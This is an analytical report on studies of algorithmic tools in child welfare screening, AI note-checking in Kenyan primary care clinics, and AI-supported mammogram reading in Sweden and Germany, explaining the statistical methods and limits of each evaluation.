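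This finding rests on very few people. Only 170 of the children, about 4%, were Black, and some subgroups contained as few as 23. The researchers also split the scores into low and high after the fact. The test they had registered, which used the full 1-to-20 scale, gave a result in the same direction, but it was not significant. They saw no increase in harm among the low-scoring Black children whom workers now left alone, though they could have missed one in a group this small. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank, but not significantly. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for these gaps, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a problem with a statistical command.

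### Better choices without following the score

Workers with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so the benefit cannot have come from following it. A high score means that removal is likely, not that another visit would help. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had had an investigation in the previous year. Suppose one child has a 30% risk of serious harm, which another visit would cut to 28%, and a second child has an 8% risk, which a first visit would cut to 3%. Visiting the second child would prevent more harm, even though that child would score much lower.

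The law also limits how closely workers can follow the score. They must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child scores 1, and should not open an investigation when a child scores 20 but the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of adding up a family's history and let them concentrate on what was new in the call. Three findings fit this account:

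- Children whom teams decided not to investigate had a harm index 0.06 lower when the team had the score. Since chance formed the groups, this suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.
- Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, although nobody showed them the score.
- Teams' notes more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old.

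The size of the benefit is harder to explain. Teams left about 70% of the children uninvestigated. If those children were at lower risk by 0.06, the other 30% must have been at higher risk by about 0.14 (0.7 × 0.06 ÷ 0.3). Yet for the whole group to improve by 0.05, the investigated children must have ended up slightly better off than their counterparts in the comparison group. Investigations would have had to prevent about 0.17 more harm per child than before, over a third of the gap between foster children and the rest. Changing which families are visited seems unlikely to achieve that much, which suggests that the true benefit is smaller than the estimate. Seeing any score on the screen may also have reminded teams to consider the family's history, a possibility Grimon and Mills cannot rule out.

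Verbatim transcripts of real discussions support the idea that workers use such scores selectively. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found that caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but rarely changed a decision to match the score. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on history and lacked context.

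The effect on decisions may also fade. In another large western county, the computer system could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created a natural experiment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares how morning and afternoon decisions changed, using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. The score reduced investigations of low-risk children and moved some other cases to a less intrusive kind of inquiry, but these effects were small and mostly limited to the first months. The Colorado trial could not follow its groups for long because the county made the score available for everyone when the trial ended.

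### Before and after in Allegheny County

Allegheny's Family Screening Tool goes further than Colorado's by recommending an investigation by default if a score is above 17 and the report involves a child aged 16 or under. A supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate. Staff use the tool only for reports of neglect and similar risks. State law requires them to investigate every report it classes as abuse.

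Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children from before the launch with about 34,000 from after it, using an interrupted time series. This method fits a trend to the months before a change, extends it, and attributes any departure from it to the change. In its simplest form,

$$Y_t = a + bt + cD_t + d(t-T)D_t + e_t$$

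where *Y* is the outcome in month *t*, *T* is the month of the launch, *D* is 0 before the launch and 1 after it, and *e* is random variation. The old trend is *b*, the immediate jump is *c* and the change in the trend is *d*.

Suppose an agency's investigation rate falls by half a point a month, from 50% to 41% over 18 months, then stays at 41% for 18 months after the agency introduces a risk score. Comparing the average rates before and after the launch would suggest that the score reduced investigations. But the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to 32% by the end of the second period, so a time-series analysis would estimate that the score increased it by 9 points. Which estimate is right depends on whether the decline would have continued without the score, and a rate cannot fall by the same amount every month indefinitely.

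The real evaluation similarly found that the launch halted a decline in the investigation rate. After the launch, investigations more often led to further action or a new report, but this gain partly faded. Decisions not to investigate may have become slightly less accurate, judging by repeat reports within 60 days.

As with Mecklenburg County's bail reform, the estimate includes the effects of other changes made at the same time. Until the launch, staff had to visit any home with a child under 7 before closing a report without an investigation. When the county fully introduced the tool, it lowered that age to under 4 and began requiring visits for home-schooled children of any age. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suspect that the lower age limit explains why the loss of accuracy was mostly among children aged 4 to 6. They therefore attribute their results to the tool "and associated policies".

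Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*, a second evaluation by the same researchers, published in 2023, used abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, as a comparison group. The probability that the county opened a case for services fell by 20% after neglect investigations, but it also fell by 18.4% after abuse investigations, so most of the decline probably had causes other than the tool. Workers also became less likely to investigate low-scoring children and more likely to investigate high-scoring ones, which is harder to explain without the tool. However, the later period ran from October 2019 to March 2021, which included the first year of the pandemic, and statistical adjustment may not have removed all of the pandemic's effects.

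The effect on racial gaps is also uncertain. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers almost 80,000 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about White children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points. It narrowed most among high-scoring children, for whom the tool also increased investigations. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because staff investigated more White families, which would not reduce investigations of Black families.

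Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had found that the launch halted the decline in investigations more strongly for Black children, which suggests the opposite effect on the gap. Both results could be right if the gap was already closing before 2016, but Rittenhouse and colleagues looked for such a trend and did not find one. The two studies used different years and models, and a trial would have avoided the dispute.

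Rittenhouse and colleagues also write that, as far as they know, the timing of the launch was unrelated to other changes in screening. That is hard to reconcile with the new rules on home visits. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, which makes independent replication more valuable, though it doesn't invalidate their analysis. They estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals by 48%, a result significant only at the 10% level. Allegheny County DHS's summary, *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, gives 73%, a figure from an earlier draft.

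### Objections and the county's replies

Critics see these tools as a way of watching the poor. Allegheny's model uses records from courts, the jail and other county services, and a family that depends on public services has more of these records than one that pays for private help. The reports it scores include complaints about inadequate housing and poor hygiene, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, and both can result from poverty.

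The Colorado data partly support this objection. Grimon and Mills calculated that selecting the same number of families by score alone would have included significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers selected without the score. Workers who had the score did not increase investigations of these groups in the same way. The danger therefore seems greater where a high score triggers an investigation by default, as in Allegheny.

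As in Amsterdam, biased past decisions can affect the scores. If staff have investigated a group too readily, its members have longer histories, so they score higher and staff may investigate them more. In Colorado, children with higher scores also had more hospital-recorded harm in each of the main racial and income groups, so the score measures more than official suspicion. But a score can rank children correctly within each group and still be too high for one group overall.

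Researchers have studied disability less. Records of treatment or support could count against a disabled parent, and a model that leaves out disability, like Colorado's, may still use other facts that correlate with it. The evaluations in both counties reported results by characteristics such as race, age or income, but not by parents' disability, so they did not measure this harm.

Allegheny County has published replies to Virginia Eubanks, whose 2018 book criticised the tool, and to a 2022 Associated Press investigation of racial disparities, which the county's Department of Human Services considers inaccurate on several points. The department's director, Erin Dalton, told the Associated Press that workers should not have to make as many as 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". An ethics review cited by the county found the tool appropriate, mainly because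 it was more accurate than earlier methods. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the tool makes decisions worse, since the right comparison is with staff working without it.

One complaint about the risk scores is secrecy. Families in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are not allowed to know their scores, according to the Associated Press report published by the Pulitzer Center, so they cannot point out mistakes in the records behind them. Larimer County, Colorado, planned to share scores with families if it adopted its tool, and one of its managers called withholding them unethical, Medical Xpress (2022) reported.

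In September 2026, Allegheny's website still described the tool as in use. The county has updated the model several times since 2016, so the 2019 evaluation covers a version that staff no longer use.

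## A language model that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

AI Consult reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and warns of possible mistakes. Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has compared clinicians with and without the tool in two studies. In the first, doctors who read the records afterwards found fewer errors where clinicians had the tool. The second followed patients for two weeks and did not establish that the tool helped them.

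Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and a year of supervised practice instead of a medical degree. Clinical officers provide much of the primary care elsewhere in Kenya too, so the results matter to public health services. But Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback, so the tool may have had less room to improve care than it would in a poorer clinic.

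### How an alert reaches the clinician

Each time a clinician finishes a field in the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model include Kenyan guidelines and examples of what deserves each colour. Within a few seconds the clinician sees one of three signals:

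- Green: a tick, meaning the model found no concern.
- Yellow: a bell for a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red: a pop-up for a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but may leave the plan unchanged.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

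### Fewer errors in the records

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In visits after the first month, which was set aside for clinicians to get used to the tool, the raters found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group that had it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

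These results include the effect of a management campaign. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that chance could explain. Penda then began telling each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved, compared with their peers, and had colleagues coach them. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might see a smaller effect.

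The raters also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of doctors scored between 0.22 and 0.29 on whether a visit contained an error. Random disagreement tends to hide a real difference, so it doesn't explain the result. Anything that sways all the raters in the same direction is a bigger worry. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

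Patients reported little difference in recovery. When called about a week after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, and chance could easily explain the gap. Only about 39% of patients answered the call. Their answers may also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

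### A trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a pragmatic, cluster-randomised trial that ran at 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Researchers assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Family physicians who did not know which group a patient belonged to then decided whether the treatment had failed. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, a need for emergency care, missed diagnoses, wrong prescriptions and death.

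Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were about 8% higher with the tool. But in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

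The raw and adjusted figures can point in opposite directions if the groups drew their patients from different clinics. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both clinics:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

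The tool looks harmful overall because most of the patients whose clinicians used it attended Clinic A, where treatment fails more often for everyone. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The real trial was just as unbalanced. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Patients seen with the tool outnumbered those seen without it in eight of the 16 clinics. The mix of clinics could explain the reversal by itself only if treatment failed about 2.6 times as often in those eight clinics as in the others. That gap is large, so differences between individual clinicians may have contributed. If one clinician with the tool had 15 failures, all 15 would count against the tool in the raw totals, but the adjusted analysis would attribute many of them to that clinician.

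The adjusted figure is the better estimate, because the researchers had good reason to expect such differences and allowed for them in their main analysis. But it depends on a statistical model. A trial that balanced the two groups within each clinic, as Penda's 2025 rollout did, would have depended less on the model. The model also pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all 16, so the fact that 14 of the estimates favoured the tool is weaker support than it seems.

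Two other features of the trial add to the uncertainty. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the other, enough to matter when each group had only about 100 failures. The clinicians without the tool had also had a chance to learn from it, because an earlier version had been available since February 2024 and the trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended. During that rollout, the share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes unprompted. If some of them were in the comparison group, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

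### Were the alerts safe?

The trial's panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or wholly unsafe or inappropriate. If a third of Penda's roughly 400,000 annual visits set off a red alert, a 4.2% error rate would mean about 5,600 bad alerts a year, though clinicians can reject them.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of the cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians ignored the advice entirely in only 232, so they had followed at least some of it in at least 484 of the cases the panel considered unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, the panel probably objected mainly to clinicians following only part of it. But the panel worked from the records, and clinicians may have had reasons they did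 not record. One clinician complained in the 2025 survey that the tool flagged injections in red even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down.

Reviewing red alerts can't reveal the mistakes the model missed, but the 2025 ratings give some idea of how common these were. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red and in 34% of those where it was green. The alert's colour is therefore informative, but green is only weak evidence that the treatment was correct.

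*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of the earlier version, which clinicians had to call up with a button. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 and found that the model gave harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. The difference may be exaggerated. In most of the cases that reviewers classed as major safety concerns, the model had failed to correct a mistake or had endorsed one already in the notes, so a clinician who kept to the original plan could count as having adopted harmful advice.

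### Better notes and better care

In the trial, reviewers read 2,000 records and rated those written with the tool more highly. The odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it. The results for specific treatments were less encouraging. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. There was also no clear difference in malaria prescriptions, in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in referrals for malnourished children, although some of these groups were small.

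One explanation is that care improved but patients' results hardly changed. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common illnesses clear up by themselves. Another explanation is that the notes improved more than the care did. The Penda studies cannot distinguish between these explanations, because their raters knew only what the clinician had written down.

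A study in Nigeria avoided this problem by having a physician examine the same patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano. Each health worker saw a patient, wrote a plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the patient independently, and later rated both plans without being told which was the revised one.

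The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers also gave the notes for 59 of the patients to academic doctors who had not met the patients. These doctors found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the error rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

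Laboratory tests checked the model's advice without relying on anyone's opinion. After reading the model's comments, health workers added 42 tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and two came back positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative, so the advice did avoid some waste.

The academic doctors may still have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, which can do serious damage years later. The physicians may have cared more about the complaint that brought the patient in, or doubted that the patient would keep up the treatment. The 59 patients were also unusual, because the researchers chose cases where the physicians had seen serious harm or a large change between the two plans. The study shows that people who only read notes can report a large improvement where people who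 met the patients see almost none, but it does not prove that better notes are cosmetic.

Users' favorable reports are no more reliable. The Nigerian health workers said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. At Penda, every clinician with the tool who answered the 2025 survey said it had improved their care, though over a third did not answer.

### How many patients a trial needs

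Whether the tool helps patients remains unsettled mainly because treatment rarely fails. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, using the usual 5% significance test:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, this gives about 10,800 patients per group. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, it gives about 73,000, because the difference is squared in the denominator.

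A cluster-randomised trial needs more people than this, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinician and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two patients who saw the same clinician. The trial had about 91 patients per clinician. Its planners assumed a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only 0.0056 (1 + 90 × 0.0056 = 1.5). With a correlation of 0.02, the design effect would be 2.8.

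| Fall in failure rate | Patients per group, before clustering | Patients per group, design effect 1.5 | Clinicians in total, at 91 patients each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 | 76 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 | 356 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 | 2,400 |

The planners designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, the first row of the table. That was optimistic for a tool whose advice many clinicians do not fully follow. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people. With a design effect of 1.5, a trial of that size could detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%.

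Running the same trial for longer would not have solved the problem, because the design effect grows as each clinician sees more patients. With 103 clinicians and a correlation of 0.0056, even an unlimited number of patients would give only as much precision as a little over 9,000 independent patients per group, which is too few to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. A conclusive trial would therefore need hundreds or thousands of clinicians, which a health ministry could recruit but Penda could not. Switching the tool on and off for the same clinicians would remove much of the clustering effect, but they would still apply what they had learned from the tool when it was off.

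A benefit too small for the trial to detect could still be worth having. The model cost about 4 US cents per patient, or US$16,000 a year for 400,000 visits. If it lowered the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, it would prevent 800 failures a year at a cost of US$20 per failure prevented, not counting software development and staff time. But the trial would have missed an equally small harm. Its estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which would mean 400 additional failures a year.

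### Rare harms

During the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and 6 died. Reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. To see how much reassurance this offers, suppose the tool seriously harms a proportion *p* of patients. The chance of seeing no such harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none:

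$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 4,693 patients with the tool, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 4,693, or about 0.64 per 1,000. At Penda's size, a rate that high would mean about 250 seriously harmed patients a year. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 patients with no cases.

The rule also assumes that reviewers would recognise a harm caused by the tool. They might notice if the model had recommended a dangerous dose, but there would be little evidence that a green tick had reassured a clinician who would otherwise have looked again. Comparing all hospital admissions and deaths avoids this problem, since nobody has to judge the cause. In the tool's group, 14 patients were admitted or died, compared with 17 in the other group, but the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so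 the tool could have nearly doubled the odds of admission or death.

The trial's abstract nevertheless calls the tool "safe", though Agweyu and colleagues warn in their discussion that finding no difference does not establish equal safety. Unlike researchers running a non-inferiority trial, they had not decided in advance how much worse the tool's results could be and still be acceptable.

Penda's staff filed 12 incident reports during the 2025 rollout, which revealed a danger that comparing averages would have missed. One report concerned a baby with low oxygen levels who died. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but the software did not display red alerts reliably at the time, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. A single report like this can justify fixing the software immediately, even if a trial would need many patients to measure the effect.

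### What the results say about newer models

When the trial was published in June 2026, far more capable models than GPT-4o were available, and the researchers call their result a "temporal benchmark". A newer model might miss fewer problems and give less bad advice, so the figure of 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts per 1,000 should not be applied to it. It might also make new kinds of mistakes, or present its mistakes more persuasively.

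Other findings depend less on the model. Treatment fails for about 2% of these patients, so a perfect tool could prevent at most about 20 failures per 1,000 patients, and a trial of any successor would need a similar number of patients to detect the same improvement. GPT-4o's red alerts were already mostly sound, yet clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five. A better model will do little for patients if clinicians treat its advice the same way, or if the notes leave out an important symptom. In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's observations in place of the health worker's. Its suggestions about laboratory tests improved, but those about medicines hardly changed. A stronger model might make better use of the same information.

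During the 2025 rollout, Penda ran AI Consult silently for clinicians in the comparison group, recording alerts that nobody saw. It could start testing a replacement at low cost by running the new model the same way and having doctors examine the visits where the old and new models disagree. This shadow test would show which model gives better advice, but not how clinicians would respond to it.

Tests on written cases have the same limit. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five other models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 such cases, which involved no patients.

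There is still little evidence from real care. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a systematic review from October 2026, included 11 studies of various kinds of AI, only five of which reported results for patients. Two randomised trials from China, both published in January 2026, tested chatbots rather than tools that check notes. One, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), studied referrals to specialists. The other, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), studied a chatbot developed with the community it was meant to serve. In Kenya's public sector, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues have begun evaluating a tool for newborn care (*Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, 2026) at two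 health facilities, far too few for a trial of survival.

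## AI reading of mammograms in Sweden and Germany

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI support. In Germany's PRAIM study, which covered more than 460,000 women, radiologists chose whether to use AI for each scan. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in both studies. The Swedish researchers also counted cancers diagnosed after a clear scan, which the German team could not yet do when it published its results in 2025.

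In Sweden and Germany, two radiologists normally read every mammogram separately. Radiologists are scarce, and because fewer than 1 scan in 100 shows cancer, they spend most of their reading time on healthy women. AI could save some of that time, but it could also lead radiologists to miss cancers or recall more healthy women for further tests.

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022 at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). In the AI group, commercial software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists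 read every examination without AI.

The trial therefore tested replacing the second reader with an AI assessment for most women. It can't separate the effect of removing the reader from the effect of adding AI, but a screening programme would make both changes together.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from its published rates.

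| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (cancers found at screening ÷ all cancers) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that the number of readings fell by 44%. This implies about one examination in eight still had two readers.

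*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports the results of a safety check that the researchers had planned after the first 80,000 women. Radiologists using AI recalled only slightly more women than those working without it (2.2% versus 2.0%), and the share of women recalled needlessly was 1.5% in both groups. The extra recalls were therefore mostly of women who had cancer.

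### Cancers that surface between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. The MASAI trial also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Doctors don't biopsy women with clear scans, so interval cancers are the main evidence of what the readers missed.

Some interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, could not have been detected at the earlier scan because the tumour was invisible or did not yet exist. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of these, so a large difference in total interval cancers would suggest that one group's scans were read more accurately. The number of cancers found at screening is a worse guide because it rises both when AI finds dangerous tumours early and when it finds tumours that would never have caused harm.

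The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the comparison group (75 against 89), fewer larger than 2 cm (38 against 48) and fewer of the types that tend to grow faster (43 against 59). Even the last difference, which is the largest, could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups (about 0.49 to 1.08) includes 1.

### Testing for "no worse than"

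MASAI's main question was whether AI-supported reading, which reduces the workload, led to an unacceptable rise in interval cancers. An ordinary significance test can't rule out such a rise, because a small trial may find no significant difference even when the real one is large.

A non-inferiority trial instead sets a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening that would still be acceptable. The new method passes if the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of the margin. MASAI's margin was 20%, so the interval for the ratio of the two interval cancer rates had to stay below 1.20. The usual approximation reproduces the published result:

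$$\frac{82/53{,}043}{93/52{,}872} = 0.88 \qquad\qquad 0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/82 \,+\, 1/93}} = 0.65 \text{ to } 1.18$$

The upper limit of the confidence interval, 1.18, is below the noninferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the trial's criterion. The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers (*p* = 0.41). The result is compatible with anything from 61 fewer to 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. The ASCO Post nevertheless said in its headline that AI-supported mammography lowers the interval cancer rate.

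The same calculation for three invented trials shows how the verdict depends on size as well as on the result:

| Trial | Interval cancers, AI v control | 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 82 v 93 | 0.65 to 1.18 | Non-inferior |
| A tenth of the size | 8 v 9 | 0.34 to 2.30 | Inconclusive |
| Same size, equal results | 93 v 93 | 0.75 to 1.33 | Inconclusive |
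| Twenty times the size | 2,030 v 1,860 | 1.02 to 1.16 | Non-inferior, but worse |

The trial a tenth of the size finds no significant difference, but AI could still have more than doubled the number of interval cancers. In the largest trial, AI is almost certainly worse, but by less than the margin. The term "non-inferior" is therefore misleading, because it means only that AI is not worse by more than the accepted margin.

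MASAI passed its test narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been about 1.21 and the trial would have failed. If AI truly made no difference, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-four chance of passing. It passed because the AI group did somewhat better, which may have been partly luck.

The margin has to be set by judgement, because statistics cannot determine whether nearly halving the reading work is worth a 20% rise in interval cancers, or about 35 more per 100,000 women screened. The judgement has to come before the results, because researchers who have already seen an upper limit of 1.18 can easily persuade themselves that 1.20 was reasonable. Increases within the margin can also compound. If a programme replaced its system three times, and each new system led to 20% more interval cancers than the last, the rate would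 rise by 73% in total.

### The German study

The PRAIM study ran at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on 461,818 women, whose scans were read by 119 radiologists. The German company Vara supplied the AI system, and some of its staff were among the researchers.

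Vara's software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. The radiologist read the scan unaided, and if she judged it clear, the software showed an alert and pointed to the suspicious area. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and those alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers is probably too strong, because the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

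The researchers put a scan in the AI group if at least one of its two readers submitted the report through Vara's viewer. This left the choice of group to the radiologists, who could see in their worklists which scans had the "normal" tag. Some cleared the tagged scans quickly in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because discussing a doubtful scan with colleagues was easier if everyone had marked it in the same program.

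The group without AI therefore received too many suspicious scans. In this invented example, AI has no effect at all on how many cancers radiologists find:

| | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read with AI | 8 cancers in 8,000 scans | 60 in 4,000 | 68 in 12,000 (5.7 per 1,000) |
| Read without AI | 2 cancers in 2,000 scans | 90 in 6,000 | 92 in 8,000 (11.5 per 1,000) |

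AI seems to halve cancer detection, only because radiologists used it mostly on easy scans.

Eisemann and colleagues learned of the habit from conversations with radiologists during data collection, and had to replace their planned analysis with overlap weighting. For each scan, a model estimates the propensity score *e*, the probability that a scan with the same tag and the same readers would be in the AI group. A scan read with AI then counts as 1 − *e* of a scan, and a scan read without AI counts as *e*. In the example, *e* is 0.8 for tagged scans and 0.4 for the others. The 8,000 tagged scans read with AI count as 1,600, and so do the 2,000 read without it. The other scans count as 2,400 in each group. After weighting, both groups have the same mix of scans and the same detection rate, 9.4 per 1,000, which correctly shows no effect.

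The weighting made a large difference to the real results:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7% to 30.8%) |
| Recalls, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) |

The researchers had set margins of 10% for both outcomes, and AI met both. The gain in detection is believable, partly because MASAI also found a gain and the two confidence intervals overlap.

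The recall result is less certain. Adjustment turned a 16% increase in recall with AI into a slight decrease. Radiologists' preference for using AI on easy scans can't explain the reversal, because correcting for it makes AI look worse. Among scans without the "normal" tag, radiologists recalled 9.2% of women with AI and 7.0% without it. The reversal must come mostly from the adjustment for who read the scan. Radiologists who used AI often probably recalled many women anyway, so the result depends on how well the statistical model separates radiologists' habits from the effect of the tool.

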